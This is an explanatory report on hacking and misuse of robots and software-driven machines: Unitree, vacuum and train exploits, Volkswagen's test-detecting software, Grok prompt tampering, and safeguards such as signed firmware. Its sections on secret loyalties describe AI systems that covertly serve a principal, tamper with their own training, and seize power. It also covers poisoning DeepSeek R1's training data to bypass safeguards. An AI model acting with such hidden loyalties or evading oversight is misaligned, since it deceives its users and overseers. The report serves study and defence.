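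The most alarming claim is that such an attack could spread from robot to robot without help. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports that Makris and Finisterre said this in 2025 of the flaw they had found, because an infected robot could look for others in Bluetooth range and attack them. Laflamme tried this in 2026 with two robots in one room, and one successfully attacked the other. An outbreak grows only if each infected robot infects more than one other on average, which a test with only two robots cannot show. Unitree has since changed its cloud service, which broke the exact method Laflamme used.

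Accounts of his work differ on which robots the flaws affect. Paganini refers to any G1 within Bluetooth range, while VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* lists only the EDU model with firmware up to version 1.5.2. The Hacker News says nobody has confirmed that the flaws affect other Unitree robots.

Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao say, in the summary of a talk for the German hackers' association CCC, that a flaw in Unitree's cloud management let them take over any G1 connected to the internet. They say they also gained root access by giving instructions to the AI agent in Unitree's robots. An intruder with that access could make lasting changes to the whole computer, whereas Burbano and colleagues' signs changed a model's choices only while the signs were in view.

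### Data sent without the operator's knowledge

The 2025 audit also found that the G1 connected to outside servers within five seconds of starting up and sent them a report every five minutes without notifying its operator. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues recorded the traffic for ten minutes on 9 September 2025, long enough for about two reports. The reports contained the robot's battery readings, its orientation, the temperature and effort of each joint, and a list of its active services. The researchers argue that sending this data without consent or notice breaks European privacy law.

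It is less clear whether the robot also sent sound and pictures. Mayoral-Vilches's longer report lists audio and visual data among what the robot transmitted, but the joint paper states that its limited inspection could not confirm this. The camera and microphones did send data over the robot's internal network without encryption, so someone on the same local network could have intercepted it. The robot also had software for streaming video to the cloud, but the audit does not establish that it sent recordings to outside servers.

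In the audit, each report held about 4.5 kilobytes, so one every five minutes averages roughly 0.12 kilobits per second. But the researchers measured about 1,030 kilobits per second on the main connection, thousands of times as much. The paper does not explain the difference, which could reflect a short burst of activity or data that nobody decoded.

Sending data to its maker does not reprogram a robot, because it does not change the robot's goals or whose commands it follows. But an owner who does not know about the connection has little reason to ask what the maker could send back through it.

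The researchers also installed an AI agent on the robot. The agent mapped possible attacks on Unitree's servers and prepared some of them, but the team decided not to carry them out. Alias Robotics developed the agent, so it has a commercial interest in the paper's conclusion that humanoids need defences built on the same technology. This does not cast doubt on the recorded traffic.

### Household fleets

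Attackers have to be near a robot to use Bluetooth against it, but they can exploit a maker's cloud service remotely. Household robots are the best-documented examples because people own so many of them.

Each Shark vacuum holds a digital certificate, a file that proves its identity to Amazon's servers. SharkNinja had given these certificates too much authority. Someone who owned one Shark could copy its certificate and use it to send commands to strangers' vacuums in the same Amazon region. *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026) quotes Edwin Shuttleworth of the security company Finite State, who called this a "classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure". Unitree had made the same kind of mistake with its cloud service.

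Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that tokay0 tested the flaw on two vacuums he had bought. He took control of the second remotely and, on models with the necessary hardware, could access the live camera, the stored map of the home and the Wi-Fi password. CyberInsider reports that he also steered a vacuum.

To estimate how many other machines the flaw affected, he watched one Amazon region for 24 hours and saw 1,517,605 serial numbers. Of these machines, 673,816, or 44%, sent replies indicating that they supported the remote-command feature, according to Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords*. He did not take over any of them, and the replies do not show that anyone else had. CyberInsider's headline put the number of vulnerable vacuums in the millions, which may be true across all regions, but he measured only one.

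Sammy Azdoufal gained more direct access in early 2026, when a company's servers gave him owner access to nearly 7,000 robot vacuums in 24 countries (Fortune, 2026). He could open live camera feeds, switch on microphones and compile floor plans of strangers' homes. He reported the problem to the technology site The Verge instead of exploiting it. Tom's Hardware identifies the vacuums as DJI's Romo model, puts their number at about 6,700 and reports that Azdoufal later received $30,000 from DJI's reward programme.

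Azdoufal's figure counts the homes to which the servers had given him access, while the figure of 674,000 counts Shark vacuums that had only responded to a message. Both flaws would have been most useful for spying. An intruder who wanted to change how a vacuum behaves might prefer a flaw in its update system. CISA's *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)* describes flaws that could let an attacker send malicious updates to several Ecovacs models. One of these flaws was a Wi-Fi key that the attacker could derive from the vacuum's serial number.

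### Who can apply the fix

A maker can often fix a flaw in its cloud service for every customer at once, but a flaw in the robot's own software remains until someone installs an update. The table shows the latest status of each fix that makers, researchers or journalists had reported by early December 2026.

| Robot | Machines tested | Where the intruder starts | State of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
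| Unitree G1, 2025 audit | Several; exact number not given | Bluetooth range | Unitree stopped replying to the researchers |
| Unitree G1 EDU, 2026 | Four; spread tried on two | Bluetooth range or the local network | Cloud gap closed in July; new firmware in September, which Laflamme had not checked |
| Ghost Robotics Vision 60, 2026 | Number not given | The robot's Wi-Fi or local network | None reported |
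| Universal Robots arms | Number not given | A network that reaches the controller | Update available since May; owners must install it |
| Shark vacuums | Two | The internet, with a certificate from another Shark | SharkNinja fixed its cloud service on 20 July |
| DJI Romo vacuums | Access to nearly 7,000 | The internet | DJI fixed it within weeks |

Owners of a robot such as the G1 can find it hard to learn whether it is safe. On 28 August, The Hacker News could not identify a firmware version that fixed the new flaws. A few days later, Хакер reported that Unitree had prepared patches for most of the flaws, but that it was unclear whether users had received them. In December, Modern Robotics wrote that, according to Laflamme, Unitree had released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September. This version reportedly blocks his attack, but he had not verified this. Closing the cloud gap did not cancel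 keys already obtained.

Universal Robots advises customers who cannot update yet to reduce their exposure by switching off the vulnerable service if they do not use it and limiting which computers can reach the arm. Shark's customers had fewer options because only SharkNinja could change the faulty permissions. An owner who wanted protection before 20 July would have had to take the vacuum offline.

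### Counting flaws

On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, launched an open database of published flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Modern Robotics reports that the first analysis of the database covers 1,134 records. An attacker could exploit 897 of the recorded flaws (79.1%) over a network or from nearby, for example over Bluetooth, while only eight required physical access to the hardware.

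The group also analysed 255 records about robots separately. In 167 of these, or 65.5%, an attacker could exploit the flaw over a network without logging in or needing anyone else to do anything, such as open a file. The group judged that 81 could seriously affect physical safety, but stresses that this is its own assessment, not a count of proven attacks. It found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 of the 255, or 49.8%, compared with 90% for AI software. Some of the other 128 may also have been fixed. For example, a careful cataloguer might not yet count the flaws Laflamme reported as fixed, because Laflamme has not checked the new firmware.

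These percentages don't measure how often intruders attack robots. A yearly rate would be the number of robots attacked in a year divided by the number in use, and the database contains neither figure. If intruders broke into 500 of a company's five million vacuums in a year, the rate would be one in 10,000, whether the database held one record about those vacuums or thirty. One record can cover a few laboratory robots or, as with Shark, perhaps more than a million household ones.

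The number of records depends heavily on which robots researchers examine and what tools they have. A vacuum is cheap and a G1 costs about $20,000, so researchers are more likely to take these apart than a surgical robot. Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tested a robotic lawnmower, a powered exoskeleton and a window cleaner, and argue that AI tools now let people without specialist knowledge find such flaws. If they are right, the number of records will rise even if the robots themselves become no less secure, though intruders can use the same tools. This conclusion also suits Alias Robotics, because the research relies on its own AI tool.

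Catalogues also follow different rules. Mayoral-Vilches writes that researchers had classified more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in robotic systems by 2020, about four times the number of robot-specific records in the 2026 database. The lower count does not mean that three-quarters of the flaws disappeared. VicOne, the security company that helped build the 2026 database, says it has tracked more than 20 public incidents and disclosures involving AI-driven machines in 18 months. That figure and the 1,134 records could both be accurate, because they are counts of different things.

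VicOne sells robot security, so it benefits if customers see robots as dangerous. But other people can check the records in the open database. The finding that most flaws can be exploited without physical contact is also consistent with the product tests, in which researchers got into the robots through Bluetooth, Wi-Fi or the cloud.

There is much less evidence of actual attacks. Surve and colleagues knew of no major, publicly documented cyberattack on a humanoid when they wrote their survey, and Modern Robotics found no public evidence that criminals had used the Shark flaw. But intruders have hijacked other household robots, and a lack of reports is weak evidence of safety when the likely crime is spying, because owners may not notice someone watching a camera feed.

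### Control without an ethical layer

The researchers took control of these robots through missing logins, shared keys and careless cloud permissions. Adding or removing ethical rules would not have changed any of these weaknesses. Vanderelst and Winfield think that a driverless car without ethical rules would be far harder to turn into a weapon. The tests did not include a driverless car, but they show that intruders can take control of other robots without exploiting an ethical layer.

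Gaining control of a robot is only part of turning it into a weapon. In the shell game, the aggressive robot had to predict where the player was going to mislead it. An intruder who steers a Vision 60 through its cameras can make such predictions himself, without software that locates people or represents what they want. Switching off a heavy robot's collision detection requires even less, since the robot could then hit someone while carrying out an ordinary task. Spying requires no prediction, and the DJI flaw exposed camera feeds and floor plans, which are both useful to a burglar.

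An ethical layer could still help an intruder who wanted to attack many people at once. One person can steer only a few robots at a time, but by changing a score he could direct thousands without further attention. However, planning software that penalises collisions could give him the same opportunity, even if it had no ethical rules.

The tests therefore weaken the claim for collisions and spying. They are less relevant to manipulation, because none of these researchers tested a robot that had a detailed model of a person's habits. The researchers also didn't use a robot to attack anyone, so even for collisions the tests show only that an intruder could take control of a robot, not that he could reliably hurt someone with it.

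## Misuse that has happened

Security researchers generally stop once they control a machine, but other people have used such control for their own benefit or been accused of it. The best-documented cases involve the machines' makers, who write the software and so don't need to break in. Several cases concern cars, trains or a chatbot rather than robots, but software determined how each of them behaved, and somebody apparently used it to serve a narrow interest.

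### Cars that ran clean only in tests

Starting with the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States whose engine software could detect an official emissions test. The test takes place indoors, with the car's wheels on rollers and a driver following a fixed pattern of speeds. According to a notice of violation that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sent Volkswagen in September 2015, the software recognized a test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. A car on rollers speeds up and slows down for many minutes while its steering wheel barely moves, which almost never happens on a road.

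DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that Volkswagen admitted to a second calibration, or set of engine settings, intended to run only during certification. The software ran the emissions controls fully when the readings matched an emissions test and turned them down in normal driving. This resembles a backdoor in reverse, because the cars met the rules only when the trigger, the test, was present.

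The engineers who exposed the software had set out to help show that diesel cars could be clean. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, paid for tests of diesel cars sold in the United States because it wanted to persuade European legislators that low emissions of nitrogen oxides were feasible. A laboratory at West Virginia University ran the tests between March and May 2013, according to the laboratory's timeline, CAFEE (2019).

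*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports on three cars driven over five routes in California with portable measuring equipment. The first car emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and the second 5 to 20 times, though both passed the official laboratory test. The limit was about 0.043 grams per kilometre and the first car emitted 0.022 grams per kilometre in the laboratory, so it emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road.

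The team had looked for innocent explanations. None of the cars showed a fault, all had low mileage, and their engines were already warm, which should keep emissions low. The third car used the same type of exhaust treatment as the second but exceeded the limit only on hilly rural roads, so the technology could work outside a laboratory. The second car met the limit while cruising at 120 km/h on some flat stretches of a trip of nearly 4,000 km, so it might have passed a short motorway check.

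Thompson and colleagues accused nobody, and warned that results from three cars might not apply to others. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two high-emitting cars as Volkswagens. Volkswagen issued a voluntary recall in December 2014, but its engineers did not admit the cheating to Californian regulators until 3 September 2015. That was more than two years after the road tests, and at least six years after the first of the cars went on sale.

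EPA made its accusation public on 18 September. A week later it announced that it would start screening for such software, and in November it accused Volkswagen of fitting the software to some 3.0-litre models as well. The company then conceded that all its 3.0-litre diesels in the United States had contained it since 2009, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Those cars emitted up to nine times the limit, and the 2.0-litre models up to 40 times. Together, the two groups came to about 590,000 cars in the United States, and the Congressional Research Service cites reports of 11 million worldwide.

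Volkswagen benefited because it could advertise the cars as "clean diesel". Buyers did not get the clean cars they paid for, and people who breathed the exhaust faced a health risk they didn't know about. In June 2016, EPA announced a settlement worth up to $14.7 billion, which resolved a claim that the advertising was deceptive. In January 2017, the company agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay another $4.3 billion, and a grand jury indicted six executives and employees, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. The two sums total up to $19 billion, or about $32,000 for each affected car in the United States.

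### Trains that stopped in a rival's workshop

Volkswagen confessed. Newag, a Polish train maker, denies that it did anything wrong, and is suing the people who say it did.

The Lower Silesian Railway sent some of its Newag Impuls trains to SPS, an independent repair company, for inspection, and they would not start again. RAILTARGET, a railway news site, reports that SPS tried to tow one of them away with a working Impuls, but when workers coupled the two, the working train stopped as well. Another Impuls broke down in much the same way at a workshop in Szczecin. With more than half of its trains out of service, the railway had to change its timetable and find replacement trains, and SPS faced contractual penalties of several thousand złoty a day.

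Newag said that a "safety system" had blocked the trains, but the 20,000 pages of production documentation did not mention one. SPS hired Dragon Sector, a group of security researchers, to examine the software. Spider's Web's *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (2026) summarises what they reported. Some trains contained a counter that disabled them after they had stood still for too many days, as happens during a long overhaul. Another mechanism used satellite positioning to detect when a train was at an independent workshop, and blocked it there. The driver's screen showed faults that, on this account, did not exist.

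The breakdowns began in 2022. The researchers got the trains running again and published their findings in December 2023. If the findings are right, the locks would have helped Newag win repair work back from its competitors, while harming SPS, the railway and its passengers.

Newag maintains that it never programmed its trains to punish customers for going elsewhere, and argues that outsiders who interfere with the software could endanger passengers. In 2024 it sued SPS and members of Dragon Sector in Warsaw for defamation and gross copyright infringement (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024, *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins*). Proceedings opened that August. According to Woźniak's *Newag admits*, the company conceded that Dragon Sector had not modified the software. If so, the researchers cannot have added the locks, but the concession does not establish who did. It also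 may not defeat the copyright claim, which could concern how the researchers copied or analysed the code.

By March 2026 Newag was pursuing two lawsuits. It sought more than 6.4 million złoty in Warsaw for copyright infringement and unfair competition, and more than 5.1 million in Gdańsk, partly for damage to its reputation. Poland's competition authority had opened an inquiry into the company's practices. Spider's Web reports that forensic and cybersecurity experts describe the locks as deliberate. Their assessment is evidence about what the software did, but the claim that Newag ordered it remains an allegation.

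### Changes to Grok's instructions

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs a chatbot called Grok, which answers users in public on the social network X. In 2025 its standing instructions, known as a system prompt, changed at least twice in ways that the company disowned.

In February, Grok briefly left out unflattering information about Musk and Donald Trump. Igor Babuschkin, an engineering lead at xAI, said an employee had told Grok to ignore sources that mentioned either man spreading misinformation. The company reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out, according to *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*.

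On 14 May, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone changed Grok's instructions again, and it began to bring up alleged violence against white people in South Africa in answers about other things. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* quotes part of the instruction, which applied "even if the query is unrelated". People noticed the change because it affected unrelated answers. An instruction that slanted only the answers about South Africa might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

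xAI's statement, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces, calls the change unauthorised and a violation of the company's policies and values. Whoever made it had got round the review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) notes that xAI did not disclose who that was.

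Grok soon also cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. When The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reported this, xAI had not said whether it was connected to the change of 14 May. The company later blamed that change.

xAI promised further checks on employees and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It also began to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Anyone could now read that Grok was supposed to be "extremely skeptical", a phrase that *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* picks out. Publication lets outsiders examine each change, but they have to trust that the published text is the text in use. It also reveals nothing about the weights.

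The February instruction protected the reputations of two powerful men, one of whom owned the company. It is harder to tell who gained from the May change, because the motive depends on who made it. The episodes also blur the line between maker and intruder, since by xAI's account an employee had legitimate access to its systems but no permission to use it in this way. Outsiders have only the company's word for that, and a maker that had approved such a change would have a reason to call it unauthorised.

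### Hidden loyalty

In July 2025 people noticed that xAI's Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI acknowledged this but said it was unintended and had emerged from information the model had about its origins. A tendency like that may lie in the model's weights, so deleting a sentence from its instructions would not necessarily remove it.

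Researchers have since asked what would happen if someone gave a model such a tendency on purpose. Most of them call this a secret loyalty. *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a 2026 proposal for research, sets three conditions:

- someone has intentionally caused the model to advance a particular actor's interests
- that actor, the "principal", is identifiable, such as a government, a company or an executive
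- nobody has disclosed this to the people who operate, audit or use the model

The conditions exclude a chatbot that must recommend its company's products under a published rule, because the loyalty is open and customers or regulators can object to it. They also exclude emergent misalignment, because a model that praises villains in general does not serve any particular person or group.

*AI loyalty* (2020) argues that many AI products have built-in conflicts of interest and subtly benefit their makers at users' expense. Doctors, lawyers and financial advisers have duties to their clients, but AI systems face no comparable requirement to act in a user's best interests. The paper recommends that designers minimise such conflicts and make any that remain visible. A care robot that steers residents towards its maker's pharmacy would fail that standard even if it had no other secret aims.

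*A research agenda for secret loyalties* describes hidden loyalties as ranging from narrow to broad, both in when they operate and in what they make a model do. At the narrow end, a password or a signal from the surroundings sets off one fixed action. The locks that Dragon Sector reported in the Impuls trains would fit this description, although they were ordinary code. At the broad end, a model would look for opportunities in every conversation and decide how to exploit them. A care robot of that kind might recommend a product to one resident and discourage another from calling a competitor's doctor, without specific instructions to do either. Each recommendation could look reasonable on its own, which would make the loyalty hard to find.

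More capable AI could also spread a loyalty without human help, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to put the test-detecting software into each generation of cars. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes a scenario from Davidson (2026) in which AI systems take over AI research and tamper with their own training so that their successors have the same loyalty. In the worst version, they eventually seize power for whoever they are loyal to. *Secretly Loyal AIs* calls hidden loyalty one of the most plausible routes to a coup carried out with AI, but also calls the problem very tractable because many tools to reduce the risk already exist.

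The arguments about secretly loyal AIs concern the future. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that catastrophic harm would require three conditions at once, the first being that the principal can train the AI to be loyal at all. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) consider simple backdoors already feasible, but judge that current models lack the situational awareness, intelligence and independence to scheme for someone across many situations. They expect that models may develop these abilities soon.

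There is no publicly confirmed case of a deliberate hidden loyalty in a deployed model. So far, researchers have built only narrow ones, in experiments with open-weight models. The closest real case in this literature appears in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, which cites a deployed model that systematically consulted a particular person's views. The description matches Grok 4. The behaviour would count as a hidden loyalty only if somebody intended it, and xAI says nobody did. It was also barely concealed, since users could watch the model search for Musk's posts.

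Banerjee and Aarne describe someone deliberately altering a commercial model without breaking into the company's computers. A security researcher who calls himself Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used it when training its R1 model. In 2025 he showed that the text let users get past the model's safety restrictions. Anyone who knew about the change could use it, so it weakened the model's safeguards but did not make the model serve a particular person or group.

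### Owners who removed a limit

Volkswagen turned down the emissions controls on its customers' cars, and many American owners of diesel pickup trucks have done much the same to their own. They or a garage plug a small device into the truck and load new engine software, which lets it run without its particle filter and other exhaust treatment. The owner avoids the cost of maintaining that equipment and may get more power and lower fuel consumption, while other people breathe the added pollution.

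In November 2020, the EPA's enforcement staff estimated that owners had removed the emissions controls from more than 550,000 diesel pickups over about a decade, close to the number of cars in the American Volkswagen case. The staff expected these trucks to emit more than 570,000 tons of extra nitrogen oxides over their lifetimes, or about one ton each. They based the estimate on evidence from investigations of companies that sold the parts and software, so its accuracy depends on how well those sales represent what owners installed.

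A few people at Volkswagen could alter hundreds of thousands of cars through the factory without the drivers knowing, whereas altering the trucks took hundreds of thousands of separate decisions by people who knew what they were doing. An owner who wants to disable a limit can affect only his own machine, unless somebody sells the method. In the truck case, sellers made the change possible on a large scale, as the factory had for Volkswagen, and they were also the easiest people for an investigator to find.

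In 2017, some drone owners found ways to remove the height limits and no-fly zones in drones made by DJI, using settings the company had left accessible in its software. DJI blocked that method, but in January 2025 it stopped enforcing most of its no-fly zones in the United States and began showing pilots warnings instead.

Some Tesla drivers got around a sensor without reprogramming the car. They hung weights on the steering wheel so that the car would register a driver's hands when there were none.

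### Strangers in the vacuum cleaner

In May 2024 intruders took over Ecovacs Deebot X2 robot vacuums in several American homes. The Australian broadcaster ABC reported the attacks that October. Daniel Swenson, a lawyer in Minnesota, heard his vacuum make a noise like a broken radio and saw in the vacuum's app that a stranger was using its camera and remote control. He changed his password and restarted the robot, but it began to move again, and a voice shouted racist abuse through its speaker in front of his family.

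On the same day, a Deebot in Los Angeles chased its owner's dog while someone shouted through it. A few days later, another in El Paso, Texas, woke its owner with racist insults, which continued until he unplugged it. Nobody seems to have made money from these attacks. The intruders amused themselves or enjoyed frightening people, and the families lost their sense of privacy at home.

Ecovacs attributed Swenson's case to credential stuffing, in which an intruder tries passwords stolen from other websites. That could explain how someone got into the account, but the camera had a separate PIN. Two researchers had shown in December 2023 that only the app checked this PIN, not the robot or the company's server, so an intruder could bypass it. Ecovacs said it had fixed the flaw, but the researchers considered the fix insufficient. The attacks are therefore one of the few cases in which people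 were apparently harmed through a kind of weakness that researchers had already made public.

The reports describe intruders driving the robots and speaking through them, which the remote-control feature allowed. They do not describe altered software.

There is no well-documented case of an intruder injuring a person by taking over a robot, but intruders have injured people through other machines. In January 2008 a 14-year-old boy in Łódź, Poland, converted a television remote control to switch the points on the city's tramlines. Four trams derailed and 12 people were hurt. He needed no access to the trams. Because a teenager managed something similar with modest equipment, the lack of documented robot injuries does not show that such attacks are difficult.

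### The cases side by side

The times in the table run from the first known use of the change to its public exposure.

| Case | What someone changed | Who gained | Who lost | Time hidden | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen (maker) | Engine software reduced emissions controls outside tests | The company, through sales | Buyers; people who breathed the exhaust | At least six years | University engineers measured emissions on the road |
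| Newag trains (maker, which denies it) | Software disabled trains that stood idle or entered other workshops | Allegedly the company, through repairs | The repair company, the railway and passengers | More than a year | The repair company hired researchers |
| Grok, February 2025 (employee, according to xAI) | Instructions told it to ignore certain critical sources | Musk and Trump | Users who wanted the full picture | Brief | Users noticed |
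| Grok, May 2025 (unnamed person at xAI) | Instructions told it to raise a political topic | Unclear | Users who had asked about something else | About a day | Irrelevant answers appeared in public |
| Diesel pickups (owners) | New software let trucks run without exhaust treatment | The owners and the sellers | People who breathed the exhaust | Owners knew; the national total emerged after about a decade | EPA investigated the sellers |
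| Ecovacs vacuums (intruders) | Nothing permanent, as far as is known; strangers used the remote control | The intruders, for amusement | The families | Unknown; minutes once the noise began | The intruders shouted |

### Abuse that nobody discovers

Case reports include only the abuse that someone discovered, and some kinds are much easier to discover than others. Suppose intruders silently watch 1,000 households through their robot vacuums and shout at ten others. If two of the watched households find out, and all ten of the others do, newspapers can report two cases of spying and ten of shouting. In this example, 99% of the affected households were spied on, but a reader would conclude that intruders mostly want to frighten people.

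The durations in the table have a similar bias because they cover only abuses that came to light. An abuse that began in 2009 and is still running undetected would have no entry, so typical abuses could last much longer than the recorded ones.

Intent is also hard to establish, because a maker can describe a harmful change as a mistake, and in trained models it may often be one. Scientific American's *When AI Misjudgment Is Not an Accident*, an opinion article about people who deliberately bias AI systems, warns that they could plausibly deny it and that malice would be difficult to prove. Volkswagen had a second set of engine settings that ran only in tests, which is hard to explain innocently. With Grok 4, the same behaviour could come from an order or from the model's own inference about who owned it, and an outsider who saw only the answers could not tell which.

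The record can also overstate misuse, because an accusation may be wrong. The courts have not yet decided the case against Newag. Counting it as proven would prejudge their decision, but leaving it out until they rule would make misuse by makers look rarer.

Luck and money helped to expose these cases. The tests that exposed Volkswagen had a different purpose. SPS was losing thousands of złoty a day, so it had a reason to pay for an investigation. A single householder with a faulty vacuum has no such reason. Grok's answers were public, so thousands of people could compare them. A care robot that secretly favors its maker's pharmacy talks to residents privately, one at a time, and a resident may never learn what it would have recommended otherwise.

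## Technical safeguards and what they stop

Many people who misused machines already had legitimate access, so a safeguard against outsiders would not have stopped them. Other safeguards limit what a machine can do no matter who controls it, or make changes to it easier to detect.

### Encrypted rules and a secure server

Vanderelst and Winfield suggest two ways to protect a robot's ethical rules from intruders. One is to encrypt the rules so that only someone with the right key can read them. The other, which Winfield had proposed earlier, is to make the robot check its rules with a secure server.

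Encrypting the rules has a basic weakness, because the robot needs the key whenever it reads them. The shell-game robot consulted its rules about once a second, so a robot like it would have to keep the key available. An intruder with root access to its computer, such as researchers gained on the Unitree G1, could search the memory for the key. The intruder could also leave the rules alone and change the scores after the robot had calculated them.

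Encrypting the rules keeps them secret but doesn't guarantee that nobody has altered them. One common kind of encryption combines each bit of a file with a secret bit, so flipping a bit in the encrypted file flips the same bit in the original. Computers usually store a number's sign as a single bit. If the rules multiplied the player's value by 1, an intruder who knew where the file held that number could flip one bit to make it −1, turning the ethical robot into the aggressive one without decrypting anything. Engineers prevent this by adding a code that reveals any alteration, which matters more here than keeping the rules secret.

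Both protections also fail if a hacker steals the keys. Vanderelst and Winfield see "no technical steps" that would help against an unscrupulous manufacturer, and they rely mainly on the manufacturer's fear of damaging its reputation.

### When the check fails

In the 2018 design, a robot that fails the check keeps working without its ethical rules. This makes sense if the intruder wants to reverse the rules, because he ends up with an ordinary robot instead of a malicious one. But if he only wants the rules gone, he can jam the robot's Wi-Fi. A care home that found its robot's alerts a nuisance could get the same result by unplugging the router.

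Ordinary faults would have the same effect. A robot that checked its rules continuously and could reach the server 99.5% of the time would still spend about 44 hours a year without those rules.

The robot could instead stop, as in the 2016 version of the paper, or return to the last set of rules that passed the check. The table applies each response to a robot that reminds a patient to take her medicine.

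| Response to a failed check | If an intruder alters the rules | If an intruder blocks the connection |
|---|---|---|
| Work without ethical rules | The altered rules have no effect, but the patient loses the protection of the original ones | The patient loses that protection although nobody has changed the rules |
| Stop | The robot cannot follow the altered rules, but the patient gets no reminders | Anyone who can jam the Wi-Fi can switch the robot off |
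| Return to the last verified rules | The robot restores the good copy | The robot carries on, but cannot receive corrections |

The last response works only if the robot can tell altered rules from a lost connection, which it can do if the rules carry a digital signature that it can verify by itself. The stored copy of the rules should still expire, or an intruder could keep a faulty rule in force by blocking every correction. Once the copy expires, the robot needs a safe way to stop.

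### When stopping is dangerous

A fixed factory arm can usually stop safely by cutting its own power. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) explains that a walking humanoid cannot do this because it falls over without power. To stop safely, it must stand still and keep its balance, which depends on its control software, and engineers do not yet have a certified way to make it do so.

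A robot's fall can be worse than a collision. If the centre of mass of a 40 kg robot drops half a metre, the fall releases about 200 joules (40 × 9.8 × 0.5). The same robot walking at 2 metres per second has 80 joules of kinetic energy (½ × 40 × 2²).

*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes an emergency stop in which a fallback controller keeps the robot balanced and brings it to a safe posture, while a monitor predicts from the robot's current state whether this will succeed. During a fast run or a jump, forcing the robot to stay upright can be worse than a controlled fall. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) describes software that chooses between staying upright and falling in a controlled way. In simulation, a G1 robot stopped successfully from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states unlike those in its training, and failed from about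 6,500. An intruder who controlled the computer that moves the legs could also change this software, so it protects people from accidents better than from sabotage.

A robot that stops can also hurt the person wearing it. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes an accident, acted out by volunteers, in which a warehouse worker's powered exoskeleton loses power as he lifts a box. Its stiff arms prevent him from shielding his face, and a paramedic cannot move his injured arm. The volunteers who investigated recommended a fail-safe to keep the exoskeleton from freezing under load.

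A medicine robot that stops is unlikely to injure anyone directly. But a patient who relies on it may miss her insulin, so it should alert a person before it shuts down.

### Signed software

A digital signature lets a robot check who issued its software and whether anyone has changed it since. The maker first runs the software through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number called a hash. Changing one character of the file almost certainly changes the hash. The maker then transforms the hash with a secret key, and the robot reverses the transformation with a matching public key.

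RSA, a widely used signature method, uses very large numbers, but small ones show the principle. Suppose the software's hash is 4, the secret key is 7 and the public key consists of 3 and 33. The maker raises 4 to the seventh power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. The robot raises 16 to the third power, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the hash the robot calculates from the software.

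If an intruder adds a minus sign to the code, the hash changes and the numbers no longer match. To sign the altered code, he needs the secret key, 7. He could work it out in this example because 33 is easy to factor into 3 × 11, but real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, which nobody can factor in a practical amount of time.

A signature check works only if nobody has altered the program that performs it, so engineers arrange the checks in a chain. At start-up, a small program built permanently into a chip checks the signature of the next program before running it. That program checks the operating system, which in turn checks the software that controls the robot. If any check fails, the robot does not start, or it loads an older signed copy. The chip should also store the lowest version number it may accept. Otherwise, an intruder could install an old version with a valid signature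 and a known flaw.

This chain can block a malicious update and remove an intruder's changes to the signed programs when the robot restarts. It does not stop the intruder from exploiting a flaw in a signed program while it runs, as Laflamme did with the G1's setup program. The intruder could return after every restart until somebody fixed the flaw.

The chain also protects only the files that the maker includes in it. If a robot's programs were signed but its settings, weights or standing instructions were not, it would start normally even after someone had corrupted those unsigned files. The backdoor that Al Nahian and colleagues planted was contained entirely in a small set of numbers that the robot sent with each request, so signing the central model would not have exposed it. A signature also shows only where software came from, not whether it was designed to deceive. Volkswagen's software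 for cheating emissions tests would have passed every signature check if the company had signed it.

### Limits outside the main software

Separate safety hardware can protect people even after an intruder takes over the main computer. A small controller measures the robot's speed and force through its own wiring, and cuts power to the motors if either exceeds a fixed limit. If the controller accepts no commands from the main software, an intruder cannot switch it off remotely. Laflamme says he could remotely switch off the G1's collision detection.

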